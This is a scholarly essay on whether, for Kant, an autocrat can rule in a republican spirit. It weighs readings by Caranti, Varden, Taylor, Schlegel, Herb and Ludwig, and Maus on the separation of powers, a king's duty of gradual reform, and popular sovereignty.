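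Caranti excludes the worst monarchies by considering only those that still observe the rule of law, but this means he is comparing law-abiding kings with ordinary voters. Voters need not treat a ballot as a chance to serve themselves either. Caranti quotes Jean-Jacques Rousseau, from whom Kant took much of his idea of the general will, as saying that an assembly asks its members whether a proposal conforms to the general will, not whether they approve of it. A people that took Rousseau seriously would regard a selfish vote as improper, just as Caranti's king would regard an openly selfish law. People in some democracies think voters are permitted to be partisan, but a democracy could do without that permission.

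Caranti accepts a good deal of this and favours what he calls a republican democracy. If voters and deputies accept the burden of representation, he sees no reason why a democracy should be despotic, and he thinks it would be better than the alternatives because citizens could check whether those in power were pursuing the common good. Kings and oligarchs are strongly tempted to abuse their power, and nobody else has enough power for competing interests to cancel theirs out. He grants that they have served partisan interests more often and more effectively than democracies have. Caranti therefore agrees with the autocrat's defenders that one man can rule from the standpoint of the general will, but he also gives a reason not to entrust one man with power. He uses the same distinction between what a form of rule permits and what it is likely to produce to reconcile Kant's preference for monarchy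 in 1795 with his warning about autocracy in 1797.

### Separate powers without an elected legislature

Other readers rely on Kant's official definition of republican government as the separation of executive from legislative power. Taylor reports that Cronin (2003) and Kersting (1993) consider this separation sufficient. Kant mentions no other condition when he defines the term, and except in the case of ancient democracy, he seems fairly indifferent to who holds supreme power. If these readers are right, an autocrat who makes the laws and leaves ministers and courts to apply them has a republican government, whatever his motives.

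In *Essay on the Concept of Republicanism* (1796), published a year after Kant's essay, Schlegel imagined a state in which a hereditary nobility makes the laws and a hereditary ruler executes them. The powers are separate, but neither party represents the people. Schlegel asked how Kant could equate republicanism with the separation of powers and also claim that it is possible only through representation. A defender of Kant can reply that the nobles would be representatives if they legislated from the standpoint of the general will. This reply is fair, but it concedes that separation alone is not enough. A republican government then needs both separate powers and lawmakers with the right purpose, which is roughly Caranti's position. He points out that a separate legislature and executive can still agree to pass and enforce partisan laws.

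Kersting's support for this view is also uncertain, since Taylor notes that Kersting argues elsewhere that Kantian republicanism requires representative democracy. According to Taylor, the passage in which Kersting treats the separation of powers as sufficient shows how little separation does to bring laws into line with the general will. Taylor thinks separation is necessary but insufficient, because he reads Kant in 1795 as discussing only the executive.

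### Legitimacy without democracy

Helga Varden starts from a different question, which is when people are obliged to obey a state. Some readers take Kant to think that they must obey anyone who manages to rule them. Varden (2010), in *Kant's Non-Absolutist Conception of Political Legitimacy*, argues that, for Kant, a state must have certain institutions before people are obliged to obey it, and that a monarchy can have them. On this reading, whether a state is an autocracy, an aristocracy or a democracy does not settle whether it is legitimate.

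She works out what this would require of a monarch who holds legislative, executive and judicial authority. He must act as a public person with no private stake in his decisions, so he may own no private property. Kant says that if the sovereign owned something alongside his subjects, a dispute could arise between them that no judge could settle. The monarch must also restrict everyone's conduct in the same way, so he has to rule by enacted laws, not daily decrees. When he judges a case or enforces a verdict, he must keep to powers that the law has defined in advance.

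Because Varden's monarch claims the sole right to use force, he must also ensure that no subject's freedom depends on the choices of other private persons. If landowners could stop a man from reaching his neighbours, the state would have to open a legal route, for instance by building public roads. If someone has no means and can get them only through charity or an employer's decision, the state must provide tax-funded relief. Varden thinks a state that takes no such steps is illegitimate and that its subjects have no obligation to obey it.

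In the conference abstract *The General Will and Reform in Kant's Legal-Political Philosophy*, Varden says that democracy is not necessary for legitimacy and that a majority's agreement to a law does not make the law legitimate. She holds that a state can be minimally just despite serious faults if it legally recognises each person's basic rights. She adds that peaceful reform is possible in a state that bases its use of force on those rights and has "at least one active citizen", meaning someone who takes part in political rule. In an autocracy, the autocrat could be that citizen. In *Self-Governance and Reform in Kant's Liberal Republicanism* (2016), she argues that Kant leaves room for different political systems that grew out of different historical and cultural circumstances.

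Varden makes it plausible that subjects can have a duty to obey an unelected ruler because his state secures their rights, and not merely because he is strong. But a state can deserve obedience and still fall short of what right requires. She distinguishes a "pure" republic, in which all officials represent the people by acting under public law, from a "true" republic, in which the people also act through elected deputies. A king could establish only a pure republic, and she thinks he would then have to work towards a true one.

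Varden's argument is also hard to reconcile with Kant's later terms. She requires rulers to regard themselves as representing the sovereign, and says that those who take themselves to be the sovereign leave their people in the state of nature, where rights are only provisional. But the *Metaphysics of Morals* defines an autocrat as the sovereign and a monarch as the sovereign's representative, so an autocrat could meet Varden's condition only if he stopped thinking of himself as an autocrat.

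### Whether one person can keep the powers apart

By Kant's definition, an autocrat who also executes the laws he makes is a despot, however conscientious he is. Caranti accepts this rule, writing in a note that a regime is evidently despotic if the same person or group holds any two of the three powers. This makes his use of Frederick II awkward, because Frederick could have looked at every question from the standpoint of the general will and still have held more than one of these powers.

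An autocrat can avoid the difficulty by leaving execution to others, as Kant's unpublished note on monarchs, autocrats and despots allows. The king's power to dismiss his ministers whenever he likes need not undo this separation, because Kant gives a similar power to any sovereign lawmaker, including a parliament. As Taylor points out, the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:317) allows the legislature to depose the ruler who heads the executive or reform his administration, although it may not punish him. But the king becomes a despot if he tells his officials how to decide particular cases. Suppose a miller sues a count who has diverted his stream. If the king writes to the court that the miller must win, he has taken over the judge's work, even if the miller is in the right.

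It is harder to defend an autocrat who both makes and executes the laws but promises to do the two jobs separately, as Varden's monarch does. One argument for him is that anyone who reasons through a syllogism asserts both premises himself, and this does no harm as long as he does not confuse them. Another is that Kant says the same person cannot be lawgiver and executor "at the same time", which might leave room for a king who makes laws at one time and applies them at another.

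Suppose this king has put a duty on imported grain, and his officials tell him that his brother's ship has just docked with a cargo of it. As executor he has to collect the duty. But he can also rule that the cargo is seed, not grain, or put off the decision until the evening and then, as lawmaker, exempt the port his brother uses. A king who leaves execution to others can change the law too, but by then his brother has paid. The practical value of having somebody else apply the law is that the lawmaker has to accept its results in cases he did not foresee, including those that embarrass him.

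Varden could answer that such evasions are unlawful, since enacted law defines what the king may do as executor. They are, but no one may coerce him, and he decides what the law means. If he nevertheless collects the duty from his brother every time, he has kept the two functions apart in everything he does, and Kant would have good reason to prefer him to most kings. He still does not fit Kant's definition, which requires the powers themselves to be separate and makes no exception for people who hold both and use them well. In 1797 Kant repeated, without qualification, that a government that also made laws would be despotic (6:316). The view that an autocrat can be fully republican is therefore tenable only for one who gives up executing the law. An autocrat who keeps both powers can at most resemble a republican ruler.

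### Spirit, letter and analogy

Kant may have meant only that an autocrat's rule can resemble republican rule. He writes that an autocracy can govern in accordance with the spirit of a representative system, not that it can have such a system. In 1798 he writes that a monarch's laws can be analogous to those a people would give itself. A sceptic could take both expressions to mean "nearly, but not quite". In Johnston's translation, Kant even says that monarchies can "come close to the spirit" of a representative system.

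The German gives the sceptic less support. Kant's word is *gemäß*, which means "in accordance with", so he thinks an autocrat can fully conform to this spirit. "Analogy" was also a technical term for him. In the *Prolegomena* (1783) he defined it as a perfect similarity between two relations, even if the things related are quite different, and not, as people usually suppose, an imperfect similarity between two things. In this sense, an autocrat's law can stand in exactly the same relation to his subjects' freedom as a law they make for themselves. So the phrase is no reason to think that the autocrat's laws must be worse.

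Zöller (2022), in *"True Republic." Kant's Legalist Republicanism in Its Historical and Systematic Context*, distinguishes an inner or spiritual republicanism from an outer or literal one. He traces part of the distinction's background to the Romans, who defined their republic against kings but also held that laws, not men, should rule, and that the laws should bind rulers and ruled together in pursuit of the common good. Someone who cares mainly about the rule of law can accept a king who respects it, and Zöller finds that this legalist republicanism tends to favour monarchy. Müßig (2021), in *The Kantian Legal Turn of 'Republicanism'*, goes further and reads Kant's republicanism as an idealisation of monarchy, in which a properly conducted autocracy is a republican monarchy. She also stresses that Kant wanted actual constitutions to come as close as possible to the republican ideal, so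 that the letter of the constitution would eventually match its spirit. He would have had no reason to ask for this if the spirit were enough.

Kant thinks that a king who governs in the spirit of a republic but without a republican constitution falls short even while he governs well, because autocracy as a form of government leaves room for despotism. An autocrat who hands every case to independent courts could take back the next one without any change to the constitution. The best autocracy therefore has this defect as much as the worst, although its subjects may never notice it.

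A king who governs in a republican spirit also lacks the check on war that Kant finds in a republic, where the people who would bear the burdens of a war must agree to it. Any other ruler, Kant argues, can go to war without giving up his feasts, hunts or summer residences. The king can try to make up for this by asking whether a people of mature reason would agree to the war, but he has to imagine the reluctance that citizens would feel directly. If he underestimates it, his subjects bear the burdens of the war.

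## The view that republican rule by a monarch is only a stage on the way to a republic

If even the best autocracy leaves room for despotism, a conscientious king has a reason to change the constitution as well as his own conduct. Some readers think Kant wanted kings to do this. On their view, a king who governs in a republican manner does what right requires of him for the time being, but he also owes his people a constitution under which they make the laws themselves. Taylor defends this reading in the most detail. It easily explains the word "provisionally" in *The Conflict of the Faculties*, since a provisional duty has to give way eventually. But Kant never says how long the king may take, and he seems to let the king decide.

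### The duty to reform

The main evidence is in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:340–341). Kant writes that the spirit of the original contract obliges the constituting authority, whoever has the power to shape the constitution, to make the kind of government fit the idea of that contract. In an autocracy this authority is the autocrat. If he cannot make the change all at once, he must change the government "gradually and continually" until it agrees in its effect with the only rightful constitution, that of a pure republic.

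Kant says that any true republic can only be a system in which all the citizens, united, protect their rights through delegates, which he explains as "deputies". A hereditary king is not a deputy, so the gradual change has to end in a representative legislature, however republican the king's own laws have been. Someone who thinks an autocrat can fully meet the republican standard might point to the words "in its effect", since a king whose laws match those a republic would have passed has arguably produced the effect already. But Kant adds the requirement of delegates after those words, so matching laws are not enough.

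The king may keep his throne, but he has a duty to give up making the law and so to stop being what Kant in 1797 calls an autocrat. As Taylor points out, Kant leaves open who should head the executive and prefers a king while reforms are under way, though Kant gives no reason why an established republic could not elect its head for a limited term.

Kant had already described a duty of this kind in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, where he contrasts the moral politician with the political moralist. The moral politician accepts only rules of prudence that are compatible with morality. When he finds a fault in the constitution, he must have it corrected as soon as possible, even if he must sacrifice his own interests. The political moralist makes up a morality to suit the statesman's advantage. He excuses unjust rule by claiming that human nature is incapable of the good that reason prescribes. Kant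 replies that people who argue this way do all they can to make improvement impossible.

A king might accept the duty but object that no state can ever become a perfect republic, so he could keep moving towards one for ever without handing over any power. Kant gives this objection some support. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he treats a constitution that secures the greatest freedom for each person, consistent with everyone else's, as an idea that nothing in experience fully matches. In 1798 he calls the perfectly self-legislating state a Platonic ideal. Kant calls such ideas regulative, meaning that people can use them to judge and improve what exists but cannot completely realise them.

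They cannot, however, realise a state in which every law expresses the will of every citizen, because somebody will always disagree. A legislature of deputies is a much more modest aim. Kant says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that a republic, once established, need not return power to those who held it before, and this remark would be pointless if nobody could establish one. The ideal gives a king no reason to keep the power of legislation, although it does give a republic reason to go on reforming itself.

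### The permission to delay

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:372), Kant calls it absurd to demand that a faulty constitution be changed immediately and violently, since nobody should tear apart the bonds of a state before a better constitution is ready to replace them. One can demand only that the ruler take the need for change to heart, so that he keeps moving towards the best constitution. In the meantime, a state may govern itself in a republican manner even though its constitution still gives the ruler despotic power. This may continue until the mere idea of the law's authority gradually comes to influence the people as if the law had physical force, and they thus become fit to legislate for themselves.

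Kant presumably thinks that a people who obey only because they fear the king's soldiers would not obey a law made by their own deputies. He also recognises foreign danger as a reason for delay. A state need not give up even a despotic constitution while its neighbours could conquer it as soon as it did, because such a constitution makes it stronger against foreign enemies.

In a note to this passage, Kant calls these permissions permissive laws of reason. They allow a ruler to keep public law tainted with injustice until everything is ripe for a complete change or peaceful means have brought that change close. He reasons that any lawful constitution, even one right only to a small degree, is better than the anarchy that hasty reform would bring. But if an unlawful revolution has produced a better constitution, nobody may lead the people back to the old one. And when a revolution breaks out,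 rulers should, in Kant's view, treat it as nature's call for thorough reform and not as a pretext for worse oppression.

Scholars disagree about what a permissive law does. Many think it suspends a moral demand, so that Kant tolerates something that remains wrong. *Kant on permissive law* argues instead that it is a moral licence, a special kind of prohibition that states the conditions under which certain actions are allowed. For reform, according to Vujeva's *Kant's Idea of the Permissive Law*, the condition is that a measure would defeat its purpose or endanger the whole reform if the ruler introduced it too early.

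This dispute affects how we judge the autocrat. If Kant only tolerates his rule, the autocrat does wrong every day he keeps his power, and others put up with it. If Kant grants him a licence, he does no wrong while its conditions hold, but his rule becomes wrongful as soon as they lapse. A licence is therefore more lenient at first but stricter later, and it becomes much more important to know when the conditions lapse.

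Kant comes closest to answering that question when he discusses states that have lost their freedom because a ruler inherited, bought or married into them. Whoever holds such a state may postpone restoring its freedom, but not forever, and only so that haste does not defeat the purpose of the law. Kant compares an endless postponement to the emperor Augustus's promises to do things on the Greek calends, a date that did not exist. If the same holds for constitutions, an autocrat may postpone introducing a republican one, but only to a time that can actually come.

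### How free discussion prepares a people to rule

In *The Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Essay "What Is Enlightenment?"*, Taylor (2012) tries to work out what should happen while the king waits. He begins with Kant's 1784 essay on enlightenment and describes its background. Johann Friedrich Zöllner had asked in a footnote what enlightenment was, while defending the role of the clergy in weddings. Members of a secret society in Berlin then debated for months whether enlightenment might harm the state. One member, the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, thought that supporters of enlightenment might have to withhold certain truths to protect religion and morals. Kant was much less worried about this and argued for free public discussion under a strong political order.

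He rejected two quicker routes because few people can break the habit of relying on priests, doctors and officials by their own efforts, and a revolution only replaces old prejudices with new ones. But a public can slowly enlighten itself by arguing in print. Taylor explains how guidance from fellow readers differs from that of guardians, who want people to think little, and in fixed formulas, because independent thought threatens their control. Readers and writers press one another to give reasons and point out each other's mistakes.

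Kant does not explain why this requires an absolute king, so Taylor supplies the reasons. Free criticism undermines the authority of clergymen and officials long before the public can do without them. Half-enlightened people may riot or demand the suppression of ideas that offend them, and a republic answerable to them would tend to give way. A king with a disciplined army can keep order and let the argument continue. This reconstruction is plausible, but it fits poorly with Kant's own career. Under Frederick William II, the threat to his writing came from the king and his minister, not from an offended public, so the army protects free discussion only if its commander wants it to.

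Taylor thinks the essay's closing image describes how the process ends. In the image, nature has cared for a seed under a hard shell, and the seed is the human calling to think freely. Once the seed emerges, free thinking gradually makes the people capable of acting freely. Eventually it also affects the principles of government, which finds that it benefits from treating human beings, who are now more than machines, according to their dignity. Taylor takes the shell to be the restraints that an absolute king places on conduct. These restraints protect free thought while it is weak, but a growing seed splits its shell, so Taylor concludes that enlightened absolutism is eventually "self-extinguishing".

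For comparison, he cites a passage in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* where Kant likens traditional faith to the membranes around an embryo, which have to come away at birth, and its rules to leading-strings, which help a small child walk but later become a fetter. In that case the protective covering does disappear, and with it the distinction between clergy and laity.

The image of the seed alone does not prove as much as Taylor wants. Kant says that a government will come to treat its subjects with dignity, but not that it will let them legislate. His sentence is consistent with a king keeping all his power and using it better. The parallel with religion makes Taylor's reading more attractive, but he needs the *Metaphysics of Morals* to show that Kant expected the king's power to disappear, as the priest's would.

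That book also indicates which powers the king must give up. The people's deputies are to set taxes (6:325), and citizens must consent through their representatives to every particular declaration of war (6:345–346). In Taylor's reconstruction, an assembly that at first only advises the king gradually gains power over taxation, then war, and finally the king himself, whom it may depose as head of the executive. Subjects whom the king had previously only allowed to publish their opinions on a war would then be able to stop it.

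### Why a king would give power away

A king has a duty to take these steps, but Kant did not count on kings to do their duty. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he remarks that someone who has power will not let the people prescribe laws to him. Taylor therefore looks for a motive that would lead an ordinary, ambitious king to act, and finds it in the rivalry between states.

In *Idea for a Universal History*, Kant argues that no state can neglect its internal culture without losing power to the others. A king who wants to pay for an army needs a prosperous country to tax, so he has a reason to lift restrictions on trade even if he doesn't care about enlightenment. Taylor extends the argument to religious toleration, which keeps the peace at home and attracts useful people. Prussia, for example, had admitted thousands of industrious Huguenots, Protestants who had fled persecution in France. A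 free press serves the king's interests too, because critics notice waste and suggest improvements.

These reforms produce a richer and better educated people but leave all political power with the king. Taylor reports Rosen's objection that self-interest can take a monarch no further, and that Kant fell back on a vague hope that rulers would receive the right moral education. Taylor replies that a king may set up a weak assembly to hear grievances before they become dangerous. When he later runs short of money, his subjects will pay a tax more willingly if their representatives have agreed to it. The British parliament gained much of its power because kings were short of money.

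Kant's own example is Louis XVI of France, who summoned the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, in 1789 because he could not manage the state's debts. Kant says the king made "a very serious error in judgment" when he left the people to divide this burden among themselves. They gained the power to legislate, and with it the power to stop the government from running up new debts through extravagance or war. Taylor concludes from this that each step towards a republic can serve a king's short-run interest even though the steps together end his absolute rule. This requires only that the king, or more likely his dynasty, be short-sighted.

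The example answers Rosen on one point by showing that need of money can lead a king to give away political power, not merely to tolerate books and merchants. But it is poor evidence for gradual reform. By Kant's account, Louis lost his whole sovereignty at once, without meaning to, and the violence that reform was supposed to prevent soon followed. His fate also made it harder to rely on the short-sightedness of kings, because any king who had heard of it knew the danger of summoning an assembly.

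A king might borrow instead of asking his subjects for money. Kant wanted to forbid states to take on debt for their foreign quarrels, because easy credit makes it easy to go to war. Such a ban would also help Taylor's mechanism work, since a king who could not borrow would have to ask his subjects sooner. Without it, he can borrow for years before he has to bargain with them.

Rivalry between states can also hold reform back. Kant complains in *Idea for a Universal History* that rulers have no money for public education because they have already committed everything to the next war. Taylor cites an estimate that military spending took nearly three quarters of government revenue in every major European country. Foreign danger is supposed to push a king into reform, but it is also one of the two reasons for which Kant lets him postpone it. A king with strong neighbours therefore has both a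 motive to make his people richer and better informed and a respectable excuse for keeping the power to legislate.

### Preparing a people without treating it as a child

In Taylor's account, the king withholds self-government because introducing it early would turn out badly. This appears to make Kant a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, although he is the standard example of a philosopher who rejects that kind of reasoning. Taylor answers that the problem arises for any theory that covers both what a just society is and how to reach it. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, allowed restrictions on basic liberties only to prepare for a time when such restrictions are no longer needed.

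Taylor also argues that the republican ideal itself gives a king sufficient reason to rule in a republican manner, so his conduct is not only a means to an enlightened public. A king who respects free thought, leaves the courts independent, consults assemblies and refrains from conquest comes as close to a republic as his circumstances allow. The ideal also forbids him to ban newspapers that spread popular prejudices, even if a ban might hasten enlightenment, because it would violate the spirit of a republic.

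This is a good defence of how the king governs before the republic is established. It does less to justify the delay, since the case for postponing elections still rests on what would happen if the king held them now. Kant can accept this much attention to results without becoming a consequentialist, because the duty to establish a republic comes from the idea of right, and predictions affect only when and how the king carries it out. But Kant himself holds that a legislator can go wrong in predicting results, and the king stands to gain from predicting that elections would go badly.

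It is harder to see how the king avoids paternal government, since he keeps adults out of politics until they are ready, much as a parent would. Taylor replies that Kant's complaint about paternal rulers concerns happiness, whereas the enlightened king lets people find happiness as they like and prepares them to govern themselves. Taylor adds that Kant similarly thinks parents must educate a child to be independent.

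The reply deals with happiness, but Kant also objected to rulers who treat subjects as children unable to judge what is good for them. A king who decides that his people cannot yet legislate makes much the same judgement, however freely he lets them live. His judgement is also harder to defend than a parent's, because children grow up whether or not their parents approve, and because a king, unlike most parents, could lose his position by admitting that his people are ready.

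### Whether Kant meant it

The transitional reading assumes that Kant sincerely believed in reform by kings, which several scholars doubt. According to Taylor, Beiser thinks Kant compromised with the existing order throughout his career and betrayed the radical ideas of his philosophy. Williams and Cronin, who are more sympathetic to Kant, share at least some of this suspicion. Cavallar instead thinks Kant supported enlightened absolutism only briefly, in the 1780s, and was otherwise consistently hostile to it.

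Against Cavallar, Taylor argues that Kant's political theory changed little after the early 1780s. Its main elements are already in Kant's notes from the 1770s and his lectures of 1784, and he put the legal part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* together largely from old lecture notes. The late dates of Kant's clearest statements on a monarch's duties also favour Taylor. But Cavallar is right that Kant's enthusiasm had cooled. Kant still made the same demands on kings, but he seems to have lost some of his admiration for them. In 1784 he praised a large, disciplined army as the guarantee of public peace, but in 1795 he wanted standing armies abolished over time.

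Beiser's charge depends partly on *The Conflict of the Faculties*, where Kant says that progress must come "from top to bottom", through education that the state plans and directs. Beiser calls this a betrayal of autonomy, the principle that people should give themselves the moral law. In *University, Republic, and Morality*, Pasquarè (2021) reads the same pages as an attack on absolutism in absolutism's own language. Reactionary writers of the 1790s said that political reform had to wait until the people had learned to be free, and then declared that the people could never learn it. On her reading, Kant replied that governments cause the people's immaturity by adopting policies that hinder moral education, and then cite that immaturity as a reason not to reform.

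Pasquarè thinks Kant made this accusation safe to publish by sparing the king. Kant presents him as a well-meaning man badly advised by the clergymen, magistrates and physicians who tell people how to live badly and still reach heaven, win their lawsuits and stay healthy. Philosophers who are free to publish would advise him better. The king could then reform the universities, which would train better officials, who would teach the people better. The process still ends in a republican constitution, but Kant has it pass through the government because he could no longer rely on a king who tolerated a free press.

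Pasquarè's case relies heavily on reading Kant as ironic, which nobody can prove, but part of it rests on what he says openly. Kant says that the state has no money for education because it spends everything on war, that war is the greatest obstacle to morality, and that states must give up wars of aggression. A writer who only wanted to please the Prussian court would hardly have said this, or told an absolute ruler that he was obliged to change the constitution until deputies made the laws. This is good reason to think Kant sincerely wanted a republic. It is less certain that he was as patient about it as he seemed, since a cautious author would also have left the timetable to the king.

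### Telling lawful delay from indefinite rule

Kant sets no deadline for the move to a republic, and it is hard to see how he could have, since peoples differ and nobody can say in advance how many years of free discussion each will need. The more serious problem is that the autocrat judges whether the people are ready. He can keep his power year after year by concluding, perhaps sincerely, that they are not. Kant's remarks nevertheless give his subjects some means of telling whether he is still waiting for a republic or has decided to keep his power.

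Suppose a king delays the republic on the grounds that most of his subjects cannot read the laws and so cannot sensibly choose people to make them. If he opens village schools, or lets others open them, this reason will grow weaker every year. If he closes the schools and cites illiteracy again thirty years later, he is producing his own excuse, as Kant, on Pasquarè's reading, accuses governments of doing. The same is true of a king who provokes his neighbours and then pleads foreign danger. A king who argues, as the political moralist does, that human beings are by nature unfit for freedom is not delaying the republic, because no amount of time could remove that obstacle.

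Kant also requires the ruler to acknowledge that the constitution needs to change. If a king does this publicly, his subjects can compare his conduct with his words. If he secretly plans never to share power and promises reform only to keep people quiet, his plan fails Kant's test of publicity, since announcing it would defeat it. He may postpone a republic, but he may not make autocracy permanent by law. Kant argued in 1784 that one generation may not bind the next to a creed it cannot correct, and a constitution that nobody may ever improve seems open to the same objection.

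The phrase "gradually and continually" also provides a way to judge a king's progress. A king who creates an advisory assembly, lets it refuse new taxes ten years later, and then asks its consent before going to war is plainly moving towards a republic, even if slowly. If the assembly still only gives advice after forty years, he has to explain the delay. He cannot do so by pointing to the quality of his laws, because governing well and changing the constitution are separate duties, and he may have fulfilled only the first.

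These signs would make it easier to detect a king who only pretends to reform than one who reforms very slowly. A king who handed over one minor power in each generation could claim to be changing the government continually, and Kant sets no minimum speed that would refute him. It would help if someone other than the king could at least raise the question of further reform. Kant allowed something like this for religion, where people whose insight had advanced far enough could bring the crown a proposal for change. If subjects could do the same for the constitution, a broadly supported and well-argued petition for a legislature would itself be evidence that they were ready for one. But the king could refuse the petition, and under Kant's ban on resistance his subjects could then only petition again.

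## The view that only the people can make law

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:313), Kant writes that legislative authority can belong only to the united will of the people. If he meant this literally, no autocrat has the authority to make law, however good his laws are. A subject whose king refused a petition for a legislature could then reply that the king had no right to decide the matter. Some readers infer that when Kant concedes that a monarch can rule in a republican manner, he means only kings who apply laws that others have made. Others think the concession contradicts his principles and that he should have dropped it.

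### Why one person's will cannot legislate

Herb and Ludwig quote Kant's short argument in full. The legislative authority should be the source of all right in a state, so it must be unable to wrong anyone by its laws. Kant then repeats his point from 1793 that only a people deciding for itself is certain to wrong no one, and supports it with the Roman law maxim *volenti non fit iniuria* ("no wrong is done to someone who consents").

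This argument is a serious problem for autocrats because it concerns what a lawgiver *could* do. Kant claims only that one person who decides for others is able to wrong them, not that an autocrat's laws are unjust. A king who has passed only just laws for forty years could still pass an unjust one the next day. The test of possible consent applies to individual laws, but the argument at 6:313 is about who makes them, so a record of just laws does not answer it.

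Herb and Ludwig also find a gap in Kant's test of possible consent. Kant starts from the premise that people cannot wrong themselves, which explains why their actual agreement to a law would matter. But he asks only whether they could agree, and Herb and Ludwig find no theory in his 1793 essay to explain why that should be enough. In private life, the fact that I could agree to sell you my house plainly does not entitle you to move in and leave the price on the table. Someone who thinks that only the people can make law can say that an autocrat treats his subjects' public rights in this way.

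The argument at 6:313 seems to rule out parliaments as well, since deputies decide for others and majorities decide for those they outvote. Herb and Ludwig accept this, pointing out that a law would by definition wrong nobody only if every citizen agreed to it. They therefore apply Kant's claim to the state as reason conceives it, which he called the *respublica noumenon* in 1798, and not to a state that exists in experience, the *respublica phaenomenon*. In any actual state, some person or assembly, such as a king, a nobility or a body of deputies, has to stand over the people and put the idea into effect. The philosopher Ernst Bloch had accused Kant of contradicting himself by making the people the only legislator and then, a few pages later, introducing a prince who legislates. Herb and Ludwig reply that the first passage describes the idea of a state and the second describes actual states.

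Their reply clears Kant of the contradiction, but it also makes 6:313 less useful against kings, because every actual lawgiver now falls short of the idea. A critic of autocracy has to show that deputies come closer to it than a king does. Kant suggests how in *Theory and Practice* (8:296). He admits that a whole people cannot be expected to agree unanimously, and that a large state can hope at most for a majority of the people's delegates. But everyone must agree, through the original contract, to the rule that a majority is enough. Citizens who lose a vote can then regard the procedure as their own, and they will have a say in the next decision. A defender of autocracy might answer that a people could also agree to let one man decide everything. But that would be the last decision the people took part in, and it is doubtful whether a people can give up its authority this way.

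### Whether the king only applies the law

Anyone who takes 6:313 literally must explain why Kant thought in 1795 that a king could govern in a republican manner. Byrd and Hruschka offer an explanation in their 2010 commentary on Kant's legal philosophy, which Caranti discusses. They think the three forms of sovereignty in *Toward Perpetual Peace* are only three ways of organising the executive. An autocracy is then a state in which one person executes the laws, and Kant concedes only that a king may apply the law in a republican way, not that he may make it. This would also explain why direct democracy is despotic, because if everyone holds executive power, nobody is left to hold a separate legislative power. The problem disappears where the people elect a few governors, and Byrd and Hruschka believe such a representative democracy is Kant's ideal state.

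Taylor supports the same reading with details of Kant's wording. Kant uses several German terms for sovereignty in the passage, and Taylor thinks none of them shows whether he means the executive, the legislature or both. But the discussion that follows is about who should control the government. Kant also never uses *Souverän* there, the word that became his technical term for the lawgiver in 1797. Just before the passage, he writes that a republican constitution requires the citizens' consent to war and that "it cannot be otherwise", which Taylor takes to imply an elected legislature. Taylor concludes that when Kant seems not to mind how many people rule, he means how many run the executive.

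Caranti replies that Kant classifies states by who has "supreme power", and says that one person, some or all possess "sovereign power". Neither phrase fits the executive, because Kant places it under the legislature. Byrd and Hruschka themselves accept that the legislature is the sovereign power for Kant. Their main evidence is Kant's remark that democracy "establishes" an executive power in which all decide against one, but a system that establishes an executive is not itself that executive. Caranti illustrates the difference with ostracism in Athens, where the assembly began the procedure and made the decision, while the magistrates and the council only supervised the procedure.

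Kant's later vocabulary also supports Caranti. In 1795, Kant's term for "sovereign power" is *Herrschergewalt*, one of the terms Taylor considers neutral. At 6:313 of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, in a sentence that Herb and Ludwig quote, Kant explains the same word as "sovereignty" and assigns it to the lawgiver. This is not conclusive, because Kant's translator Mary Gregor, whom Taylor cites, warns that Kant's terms for the three powers are inconsistent even in 1797.

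Frederick II is harder for the executive-only reading to explain. He made Prussia's laws himself and had no parliament whose laws he could have executed, so he would be a strange example of a king who only applies the law. Kant's remark about consent to war does not help Taylor much either, because it describes what a republican constitution requires, and the concession is for states that do not have one.

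### Schlegel on majorities and monarchs

In his 1796 essay, Schlegel accepted Kant's principles of freedom and equality but argued that they lead to democracy. He says that a completely general will exists only in thought, so a state that has to act must let some actual will stand in for it, which he calls a political fiction. If one man's private will stands in for everyone's, the others are no longer his equals, and the fiction destroys the equality that was meant to justify it. Under a dynasty, one family's will would have to stand in for generations not yet born. Only the will of the majority counts everyone equally. Schlegel concludes that "Republicanism is therefore necessarily democratic" and that Kant must be wrong to call democracy necessarily despotic. He thinks Kant had described mob rule, in which the majority openly contradicts the general will it should stand for.

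Kant defined rightful freedom as the right to obey only those external laws to which one could have consented. Schlegel also argues that this is only the minimum of civil freedom. In his view, a people has more freedom when the majority, through representatives, has actually willed its laws and the whole people could will them. Complete freedom is an ideal that states can keep approaching but never reach. By this measure, an autocrat who conscientiously applies Kant's test gives his subjects only the minimum of civil freedom.

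Even so, Schlegel allows the people to delegate every power to a dictator for a fixed term, although a republic separates its powers as a rule. The dictator still represents the people during that term. If they gave him power indefinitely, they would be surrendering their sovereignty, which Schlegel thinks is impossible because the general will cannot will its own destruction. He compares a perpetual dictatorship to a four-angled circle. If a dictator stays on after his term, the people may rise against him, which Kant would never have permitted.

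Schlegel separately allows that a monarch with despotic power can govern in a republican manner if his country's political culture or condition makes a provisional government necessary and the general will could approve of it. The monarch must also promote republicanism as much as possible. Schlegel cites Frederick II and Marcus Aurelius as examples of the advantages such a monarch can bring, though he considers these cases rare.

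Two years later, Kant described the duty of monarchs in similar terms. But Schlegel says plainly that the form of such a state remains despotic, so he can praise a good monarch without suggesting that the state is a republic. Schlegel's theory is weakest on majorities. Even if every citizen has an equal vote, the same minority may lose every time. Schlegel would call it mob rule if the majority clearly acted against the general will, but he does not say who should decide whether it had done so.

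### Popular sovereignty in the text of 1797

In *Zur Aufklärung der Demokratietheorie* (1992), the German political theorist Ingeborg Maus argued that the people's authority to make law is the centre of Kant's political thought. In her view, the people had always had this authority, and absolute monarchs had usurped it. She explains Kant's ban on resistance the same way. A right of resistance presupposes a bargain between ruler and people, like the one between King John and his barons in Magna Carta, but a sovereign people has no one to bargain with. Caranti reports that Maus takes Kant's attack on democracy to apply only to the ancient kind, in which everyone could take part in the executive, which therefore considered itself the legislature's equal instead of its agent.

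Maus relies heavily on a sentence at 6:341. Having said that a true republic acts through deputies, Kant adds that once a head of state also lets himself be represented, the united people does not merely represent the sovereign but is the sovereign. According to Herb and Ludwig, Maus reads this as a plea for Rousseau's kind of direct democracy. They object that Kant is thinking of the French Estates General, which he calls "the people" although it was an assembly of representatives. They agree with her that Kant favours democracy, but only representative democracy, which in their view is the only true realisation of his republican idea.

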